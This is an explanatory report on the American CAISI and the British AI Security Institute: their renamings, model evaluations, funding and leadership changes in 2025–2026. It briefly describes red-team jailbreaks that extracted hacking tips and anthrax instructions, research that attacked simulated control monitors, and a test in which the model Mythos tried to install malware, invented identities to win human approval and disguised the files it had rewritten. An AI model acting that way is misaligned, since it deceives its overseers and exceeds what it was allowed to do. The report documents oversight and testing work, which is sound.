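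Lutnick drew broader conclusions than the tests could support. He said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST's key findings do not mention backdoors, the threat he had singled out in June. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the phrase "adversary AI", which Lutnick also used. Such language gives readers abroad reason to suspect that CAISI set out to reach a particular result, even where its measurements are sound.

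### A more careful second test

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It described its methods in much more detail and published the results on 1 May without a comment from Lutnick.

CAISI concluded that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek had reported that V4 was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives the scores below.

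| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting tools in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
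| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

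p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

Software finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a higher chance on easier tasks. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which implies that GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

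The eight-month estimate is less certain than it looks. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, and fell far behind on three others. A single ability score does not show this unevenness. CAISI also gave equal weight to five subject areas, so the three mathematics tests together counted for as much as the one hacking test, and V4's hacking score was estimated from a subset of the tasks. The gap would be much smaller if the score were based mostly on mathematics and science.

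CAISI took several precautions against bias. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek's V4 look bad. It reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to check that it was running the model properly, and it kept computing budgets and agent software the same across models. PortBench is private, so developers cannot train on the answers, but outsiders cannot check the tasks either. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from an independent foundation and show a similar gap, so CAISI's own tests are unlikely to have created the result.

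The cost comparison also favoured DeepSeek. CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability and price, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI was evidently able to publish a finding that fitted poorly with Lutnick's message of the previous autumn.

### Guidance and government purchasing

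CAISI's other published work was mostly about methods and includes two technical reports listed by NIST. NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to interpret test results. This addresses a weakness of the 2024 joint tests, whose small task sets made the scores noisy. NIST AI 800-4 draws on workshops and published research to describe the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after deployment.

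CAISI also worked on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. NIST has an initiative to make agents secure, able to work together and trusted enough for wide adoption. The international network that the United States had helped to found also dropped "safety" from its name. NIST's list includes the network's advice on measuring and evaluating AI. This cooperation continued even though it was not on Lutnick's June list.

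CAISI gained two new partners through a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government. Under the memorandum, CAISI supports the evaluation of AI models for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to them.

The GSA agreement could give CAISI's tests more influence, because developers that want federal customers have a commercial reason to do well in them. It might also draw CAISI into political disputes. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". According to the House committee, developers can show compliance partly by disclosing their evaluations. If officials asked CAISI to judge neutrality, it would have to measure something much harder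 to define than success at a hacking task.

### Same mission or new priorities?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed the June announcement. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, calling the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson pointed to the emphasis on model evaluation and security flaws, and said Congress now had to give CAISI enough resources and authority. His group had an interest in presenting testing as a bipartisan cause, since the institute needed Republican support to survive.

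Carvão and colleagues argued a month later that the new name marked a real change of priorities, from reducing long-term risk and protecting the public to speed and global competition. They thought a focus on security was easier to measure but could be too narrow. They noted that OpenAI had asked the White House in March to turn the institute into a "front door" to government for AI companies. Lutnick's "primary point of contact" closely resembles this request, but that does not prove he acted on it.

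They supported their case with an analysis of 10,068 public comments on the planned AI strategy. About 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development. These figures show what organized groups wanted, but they are a poor guide to public opinion because the people who chose to comment are not a representative sample.

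The evidence on testing itself favours Carson. The White House put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and CAISI had the skill to run demanding tests in 2026. Carvão and colleagues urged CAISI to preserve long-term safety research, but they wrote before the Action Plan proposed research on human control of AI.

But they were right that the institute's purpose had changed. The consortium's terms no longer included fairness or the labelling of AI content, and international competition had become a main reason for testing. This affected what the public learned. NIST's list includes no successor to the joint reports of late 2024 on American models, and the detailed scorecards that followed were about DeepSeek.

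The DeepSeek evaluations are also limited evidence of continuity. CAISI ran V4 on rented cloud computers and did not need DeepSeek's permission. The evaluations show that CAISI had technical skill and access to computing power, but not whether American companies were still willing to share unreleased models.

On 29 May 2026 NIST also renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and called for members, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST said the group would now focus on "AI innovation and adoption", The National reported, but all six of its task groups would work on measurement science and evaluation.

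## The British institute's turn to security

Britain removed "safety" from its institute's name almost four months before the United States did. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in Keir Starmer's Labour government, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was becoming the AI Security Institute. He said its work "won't change", but critics thought the renaming signalled a new purpose.

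### What Kyle announced in Munich

The government described the institute's focus in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025). UK AISI would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and would study, among other subjects, the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

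The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research body, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise. It would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle (2025) credited American companies with leading the way on security risks but said Britain needed to scrutinize models from every country. He also promised to share the research with allies.

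Unlike the press release, both documents mention that risks might come from AI models themselves, as well as from people misusing them. Kyle cited an international report led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on this point. A mandate limited to weapons, hacking and crime could have excluded research on whether people can keep control of advanced AI. Kyle told Parliament that the institute would be "critical" to dealing with such risks.

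Kyle justified the change by pointing to a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI abilities most relevant to national security. He also argued that Britain could not gain AI's economic benefits without managing its risks. The change may have been partly a response to the new American administration, since Vance had been in Paris only days earlier criticizing the focus on safety. This is only a guess, because Kyle did not mention the administration in his letter or statement.

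On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how the company's technology could improve public services and speed up scientific research. The department's new Sovereign AI unit had negotiated the agreement. Although it was not a testing agreement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would also keep working with the institute on evaluations. Kyle's department was therefore seeking business partnerships with a company whose models its institute tested, and it wanted similar agreements with other developers.

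### The complaint about bias and social harms

In the GovInsider article *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, Thian described the change as a move away from building reliable and ethical AI and towards fighting security threats and crime.

Kyle wrote in reply that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, which promotes safe and responsible adoption. He also said the new name reflected the priorities the institute's staff had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed that security had been the focus from the start.

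The second reply is largely right about model testing, since the institute's joint evaluations with the Americans in late 2024 did not test for bias. The first reply is weaker because neither programme, as Kyle described it, involves testing frontier models before release. The institute is the only British body with early access to new models, and it has no instruction to check whether they treat some groups of people unfairly.

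Other social harms stayed on the institute's agenda. Fortune reported that the institute would stop focusing on disinformation too, but Kyle did not mention it in any of the three documents. In June 2026 the institute still listed among its research areas "human influence", meaning the use of AI to sway people's views or reduce their autonomy, and "societal resilience", meaning how society can cope as critical sectors adopt AI. It has since featured its *Science* study of how conversational AI persuades people among its main work.

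Three of the seven research areas on the June 2026 list concern the behaviour of the models themselves. Alignment research is the study of how reliably AI systems behave as intended. Control research is the search for ways to oversee systems that are somewhat misaligned. Autonomy research measures whether models can copy themselves, conduct AI research or evade human control.

In *Reflections on AISI*, a 2026 personal essay, chief scientist Irving described how this research grew. Soon after he arrived, the institute formed a team to work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It later split this group into several teams. When the institute began its research on control, no developer had defences of this kind in place, so its staff simulated the defences and then attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems for this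 purpose.

Irving was fond of the institute and hoped to recruit his own successor, so he is not a neutral witness. But his account and the list of research areas both indicate that research on long-term risks continued after the turn to security.

### More staff and more money

According to *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from the AI Security Institute, UK AISI's technical team grew from more than 30 people in May 2024 to more than 100 by June 2026, when the institute had about 200 employees in total. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express in May 2026, gives the total as roughly 100, but that figure probably covers only technical staff.

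The institute's funding also became more secure. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, says the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. UK AISI gives the same annual figure and mentions "long-term resourcing commitments". At £66 million a year, the £240 million would last a little over three and a half years. The New York Times reported total government backing of £360 million, close to the sum of the 2025 money and the £100 million TIME reported in January 2025.

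| | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical staff** | More than 30 (May 2024) | More than 100 (June 2026) |
| **Funding** | £100 million in total (January 2025) | About £66 million a year (2026) |
| **Subjects** | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards (joint tests of 2024) | Chemistry and biology, hacking, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence, societal resilience |
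| **Time to publish** | 13 days after o1's release; four weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's | Six days after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview |

The table's row on subjects exaggerates the change, because the institute was already doing research beyond the joint tests in 2024. The growth in technical staff is the most telling comparison, because the tests depend on their skill.

The institute also pays outsiders to do research. Its Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world. These grants add expertise that the institute doesn't lose when its own staff resign. UK AISI has priority access to public supercomputing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, although it shares them with other users.

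The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported on 24 October 2026 that the government would give the institute a further £120 million. John Healey, the chancellor of the exchequer, confirmed the sum in his Budget four days later, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). This is almost twice the institute's annual budget, but its effect on yearly spending depends on how long the money has to last.

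The government's stated reasons for the spending had changed little since Munich. HM Treasury argued in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that managing AI's dangers would give investors confidence to build in Britain. The trade association techUK had asked for more money for the institute before the Budget, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) welcomed the increase.

Healey also funded new bodies whose interests overlap with the institute's. He gave £165 million to a biosecurity initiative, including £100 million for a laboratory. He gave another £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. These bodies could relieve the institute of some work, but they will probably also try to hire some of the same specialists.

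### New leaders and a new department

The institute grew while the people above it, and many of those running it, changed.

| Post | Early 2025 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Keir Starmer | Andy Burnham, July 2026 |
| Technology secretary | Peter Kyle | Liz Kendall, autumn 2025; Burnham abolished the department in July 2026 |
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | Still in post in July 2026 |
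| Director | Oliver Ilott | Adam Beaumont (interim), autumn 2025; Henry de Zoete, August 2026 |
| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung | Also the prime minister's AI adviser from August 2025; vice-chair of the institute from September 2026 |
| Chief scientist | Geoffrey Irving | Announced his departure in 2026; stays on as an adviser |

The largest reorganization came when Burnham replaced Starmer, a fellow Labour politician, as prime minister. Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the move on 22 July, along with a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government. Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister responsible for the institute since autumn 2025, kept the AI brief and began attending cabinet.

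Hogarth, the institute's chair, criticized the reorganization in Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random. Matt Clifford, a former government AI adviser, called the decision "a big mistake". The article also cites industry estimates that the upheaval could delay Britain's AI plans as a whole by six months. The institute had less to rebuild than the department around it because it moved as a unit and kept its minister.

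Hogarth's position shows some of the informality in the institute's leadership. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists a series of short appointments, the last ending on 9 December 2025. He was still chair seven months later.

Ilott, the founding director, became interim director general for AI in the department in August 2025, and the institute was one of his responsibilities there, according to his government biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as director that autumn. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said the choice appeared to cement the focus on national security. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw the appointment as a step "away from safety".

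Beaumont's background at GCHQ is weak evidence of what the institute's researchers do, and it could help them, because a former GCHQ official knows where to find the security-cleared specialists that testers need. At the end of his first few months, Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's mission had "sharpened and accelerated". The institute continued its work on alignment and control under him.

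Beaumont was still interim director when the institute advertised for a permanent one in June 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that he was returning to GCHQ and that de Zoete would take over. De Zoete had advised Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, on AI in 2023 and 2024, and his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, credits him with leading the work to establish the institute. Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026) notes that he had also been digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. The Labour government's choice of a prominent Conservative ally suggests that the institute has support in both main parties.

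Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, came from within the institute, although UKTN presented him as another arrival. According to his biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the taskforce that became the institute. Most recently he had led the institute's research and evaluation teams. By 29 November 2026, he and de Zoete were both using the title of director, as in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

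The changes among the technical leaders are more worrying for testing. Leung began dividing her time between the institute and the prime minister's office in August 2025 (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, 2025). On 23 September 2026 the government made her vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She gained influence in government, but the institute lost half of her time, and her new post there is less technical.

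Irving wrote that he was leaving to move back to the San Francisco area for his family, and that he would start a nonprofit to research alignment. He thought friction with the rest of government had in many ways decreased, because officials gave the institute more freedom as it produced results, and he did not complain of political pressure.

In June 2026 the institute advertised for a chief research officer to lead its scientific work, at a salary of £230,000 to £240,000 (AI Security Institute, *Chief Research Officer*). The director, an equal co-leader, would earn £100,000 to £162,500. The government offered far more for a research leader than for a senior administrator, presumably because AI companies pay so well. The loss of Irving may not affect the institute's results for some time, since the staff he advised can continue projects already under way.

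### Testing in 2026

Testing continued through these changes. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government organization outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The New York Times reported that security experts widely cited the institute's findings, and Irving wrote that other governments used them too.

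In spring 2026 the institute's red team, whose members simulate attacks on AI systems, took about six hours to break through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and get hacking tips from it. In another session they used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix the problems and then report back. The New York Times reported that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

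The models may still be getting safer despite that record. A red team that tries hard enough will usually find some way through, so the time and skill it needs are more informative than whether it succeeds. Six hours is a long time for a casual user, but a criminal group could easily spend that long.

In summer 2026 the institute published findings about dangerous behaviour that it had not explicitly prompted. During a test, the model Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to make them look harmless. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, which relies partly on another news report, says the institute had never before seen autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting. Kyle had described this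 kind of risk to Parliament but left it out of his announcement in Munich.

The institute also carried out Kyle's instruction to test open models from other countries. It found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 covered subjects besides hacking, so the two findings are roughly compatible. The British finding adds evidence that the gap in hacking is narrowing.

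International cooperation also continued. In September 2025 Britain and the United States agreed to exchange staff between their institutes and work on best practice in measurement. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a similar agreement in May 2026 to share research with Australia's new institute, which could also lead to staff exchanges.

The institute kept working after its move to the Cabinet Office. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 12 October 2026) reports on the institute's new technical guidance about gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models. That month Narayan said the institute's scientists were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). He was responding to doubts about access that arose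 from decisions in Washington and at the companies, rather than from the reorganization in London.

### The objection to defence and industry ties

The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of large technology companies, objected to the partnership with Dstl. In a statement on the renaming, its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), took the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence. She argued that frontier models have security flaws and that adversaries could extract sensitive data from them. She warned that superficial testing "under the banner of security" might allow these systems into military use before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, free of partnerships with industry.

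Kyle described the work with Dstl more narrowly, as assessing AI abilities with both civilian and military uses. He did not ask the institute in his letter or statement to certify models for the armed forces, and it has no power to approve or ban a model for anyone. The institute has also been willing to report serious flaws in models from every leading company, which is some evidence against the fear that its testing is superficial.

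Khlaaf's concern about independence is harder to answer. The government has dealt with some individual conflicts of interest. When Hogarth became chair in 2023, he held investments in several AI companies, including Anthropic. He sold his Anthropic shares at a price fixed to the date of his appointment, so he could not profit if their value rose later.

The conflicts between government bodies have grown since then. The Cabinet Office now oversees the institute while also promoting AI use across the civil service. The taskforce that Leung advises on security is meant to promote growth through AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in model credits and access for the new biosecurity initiative, according to techUK. The government therefore has more to lose if the institute publishes damaging findings about either company.

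There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would struggle to tell, because it withholds some results for security reasons. The New York Times also agreed not to name the chatbot that gave the anthrax instructions. In October, the political magazine The House asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew (Taylor, 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute*). A regulator could demand access and publish its reasons for a decision, while the institute still needs the goodwill of the companies it tests.

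## Two directors lost in 2026

CAISI received new instructions in the summer of 2025 but apparently had no director. Elizabeth Kelly had left in February, and neither NIST nor the Commerce Department seems to have announced a successor during the next fourteen months. In April 2026 the department chose two directors, the first of whom lasted a few days and the second about three months.

### Fourteen months without a named director

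NIST had no permanent head in this period either. Craig Burkhardt, a former government technology counsel, became acting director in January 2025. Axios (2025) reported that he could serve for 210 days, until about August. Trump did not nominate Arvind Raman, Purdue University's dean of engineering, until October 2025, and ANSI (2026) still described Burkhardt as acting director in May 2026. Slides by NIST (2025) list at least six other officials in acting posts in June 2025, including the chief counsel and the chief financial officer.

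In 2024 the Commerce Department gave US AISI a leadership team of seven, including a chief technology officer and a head of AI safety. When NIST (2026) briefed its outside advisers on 27 March 2026, its slides on CAISI named a chief of staff, Andrew Kane, but no director.

The testers kept working anyway. They published the first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025. The March slides also describe a system they built to measure how much effort it takes to hijack an AI agent. The system tries many attacks and refines the most promising ones. In April 2026, while the directorship was changing hands, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. A team that already has tasks, software and computing power can evidently keep working for some time without a permanent director.

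### The appointment of Collin Burns

The department's first choice in April was Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to his LinkedIn profile, he started at Anthropic in December 2024.

MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House pushed him out after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. He lasted four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

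Mitchell (2026) gave a different account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, written for The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Her sources said Burns was still onboarding when the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction.

In both accounts, the department chose Burns and then dropped him. They differ on whether he had taken up the post, who made the decision and why. The dispute over his status may be mostly about wording, since a new official can hold a title while still completing paperwork. According to a note under Mitchell's article, an earlier version said Burns was leaving CAISI, so his position was unclear even to a reporter with sources in the department. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated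 Press report published by ABC News in November, described him as hired and then fired within days.

The Post's account of the motive is more convincing. Mitchell's sources offered no competing reason, and she wrote herself that the appointment would have been significant because of Burns's time at Anthropic. But his employment there was on a public profile, so the Commerce Department could hardly have missed it. If the White House was surprised, the department had probably not consulted it properly, and Commerce officials evidently did not think a job at Anthropic disqualified him.

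### The quarrel with Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as more concerned with safety than other developers, which annoyed Trump's allies in the technology industry. In autumn 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company of trying to manipulate the government through "fearmongering" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Around the same time, Anthropic displeased the White House by objecting on ethical grounds to some government uses of its technology, including surveillance.

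The quarrel grew much worse early in 2026. Anthropic told the Pentagon it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Lawsuits followed, and they were under way when the Commerce Department chose Burns, who had just left Anthropic.

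Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. Mitchell noted a report that the National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to only about 40 organizations. Someone who had recently worked at the company could have advised the officials who had to evaluate such a model.

### Chris Fall's three months

Fall was a politically safer choice. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research. He had also spent three years as a vice-president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, and then advised the deputy commerce secretary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He had never worked at an AI developer, but his career had taught him how federal science agencies and the military work, which was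 useful because CAISI depends on both.

The quarrel with Anthropic reached the Commerce Department while he was in the job. On 12 June the department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, according to *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers.

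The department lifted the controls about two weeks later. Mitchell quotes Anthropic as saying that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a White House official insisted the earlier fight with the Pentagon was completely unrelated.

On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning. Axios called the departure "abrupt", and a department official told the site that the appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. According to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, the department gave no details of the circumstances. Quartz (2026) noted that a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment.

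Some evidence supports the official's version. Fall came from inside the department, as temporary heads often do, and Raman's search fits a planned handover. But in April the department had announced Fall as "the next Director", and its statement to Mitchell did not mention a temporary term. The department also had no successor ready when he left. Perhaps it meant the job to be temporary, but Fall left sooner than it expected. No public evidence links his exit to the dispute with Anthropic.

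The department expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks", but there was still no permanent leader by 8 November, when ABC News carried the Associated Press report. By then the body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). No permanent appointment is known as of December 2026.

### What an acting head can do

Raman became acting director of CAISI three weeks after Lutnick swore him in as head of NIST on 30 June. He is a mechanical engineer and had never worked for the federal government before.

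NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* describes the director's job as running the institute and coordinating with other AI work across the government. In practice, a director negotiates access with developers, hires staff, defends the budget and settles disputes with other agencies.

Raman's rank helps with some of this. As a Senate-confirmed under secretary of commerce, he can take a problem straight to Lutnick, and a company may take his signature more seriously than a CAISI director's. He also inherits the existing agreements. In March NIST listed three memoranda with frontier developers, which waive terms of service that would otherwise forbid jailbreaking. Someone still has to settle the practical terms for each new model, often at short notice. Raman can delegate this to staff, but they may lack the authority to resolve a serious disagreement with a company.

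Raman's position on the budget is more awkward. NIST also works on quantum technology, manufacturing, biotechnology and much else. A full-time director could argue for the testers' $10 million a year without worrying about those programmes, but Raman has to weigh the testers' needs against theirs.

The head of NIST is unlikely to have time for disputes with other agencies. CAISI chairs a taskforce on national security testing that includes the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. During the June dispute the Treasury, the national cyber director and the White House science office also joined the technical discussions. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said officials held scores of meetings and involved far more agencies than a single technical issue would normally require.

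Hiring probably suffers most. An acting head can approve a job offer but can't tell the candidate who will set the priorities in a year. That uncertainty matters more to a researcher with a well-paid job at an AI company than to someone who already works for the government.

### The dispute over hiring from AI companies

At the March briefing, NIST had already asked its advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster. Few people outside the companies that build frontier models have trained one or examined one with full access. Both governments had therefore hired from OpenAI before, recruiting Paul Christiano and Jade Leung.

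There are good reasons to worry about such appointments. Former employees may own shares in the company they are testing, hope to return to it, or trust old colleagues too readily. A director from Anthropic would also have seen its competitors' unreleased models, and those companies could stop sharing them if they feared leaks.

CAISI's tests of Chinese models create a less obvious conflict. Straight Arrow News reports that Lindy, an American start-up, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and expected to save millions. A damaging government report on DeepSeek could help Anthropic win back customers like Lindy. Sacks has accused OpenAI and Anthropic of trying to eliminate open-source competition, and he could have made the same complaint about an evaluation led by Burns, even if CAISI had done it carefully.

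Some critics also suspected that Anthropic's allies had already gained too much influence in government. On 17 April, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser to Biden, had used a little-known law to hire staff who went on to push for policies Anthropic supported. He and those staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. This connection is indirect and isn't evidence about Burns, but it helps explain why his appointment looked suspicious to some in Washington.

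An official can ordinarily manage a conflict of interest by disclosing investments, selling them, and staying out of decisions about a former employer. Ian Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares when he became chair of the British institute. MeriTalk and Mitchell do not mention any shareholding that Burns refused to sell, or any objection from an ethics official. If the White House rejected him simply for having worked at Anthropic, none of these precautions could have helped. A rule against hiring from AI companies would also make the testers more dependent on what those companies chose to tell them.

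Recusal works less well when there are so few developers. In June, Burns would have had to either recuse himself from a major dispute or help judge his former employer's safeguards. If CAISI had found the safeguards strong under his leadership, critics could easily have dismissed the finding, a problem Fall did not have.

One way to avoid this problem is to have different people serve as director and technical leader. US AISI did this in 2024, with Kelly as director and Christiano in charge of the tests. The British institute also advertised for a separate research leader in 2026. Former company researchers can then design and run the tests while a director without ties to any developer handles disputes and takes responsibility for the results.

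Such an arrangement offers only limited protection against politics. Researchers who sell their shares in a former employer still have it on their CVs, and a company can fall out of favour quickly. Anthropic was the first AI company whose models the government integrated into classified systems, but the Pentagon later labelled it a supply chain risk. Someone leaving OpenAI or Google for a government post can't be sure that their old employer will stay in favour with the government.

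Some people who are not supporters of Anthropic have also complained about its political treatment. Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at a libertarian think tank, said in June that the administration's priority had apparently become "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". In the same remarks, posted as R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he voiced concern about "politically unfavored actors". He was talking about companies, but their former employees have reason to share the concern. The risk is probably greatest for candidates for the directorship, since the White House is less likely to examine every engineer's work history.

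## Control moves toward the White House and the security agencies in 2026

While the Commerce Department chose and lost directors for CAISI, other parts of the government argued over who should test frontier models. On 2 June 2026 a presidential order gave the Treasury and two security agencies the lead in testing how well models can hack. A week later the Wall Street Journal revealed that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. By November CAISI had a new name, and its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

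### The struggle before the order

Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic held back in April, alarmed officials who had shown little interest in AI safety. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the administration was considering a plan for the Pentagon to test the models that federal, state and local governments use. The week before, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president, had met technology companies and trade groups about the dangers of advanced models.

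The next day CAISI announced that it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The announcement disappeared from NIST's website within days. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but not why. The article describes three factions: the Commerce Department, which had built testing partnerships with the companies; national security officials, who wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate models before release; and aides who feared that any regulation would slow American companies.

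The security officials gained influence partly because their opponents were leaving. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that David Sacks had moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology earlier in the year and that his fellow adviser Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns, though she did not normally handle day-to-day AI policy.

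Trump postponed the order in May, hours before the White House was due to announce its signing. CyberScoop reported that the draft would have given the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models. The version he signed in June allowed at most 30 days.

### What the order of 2 June says

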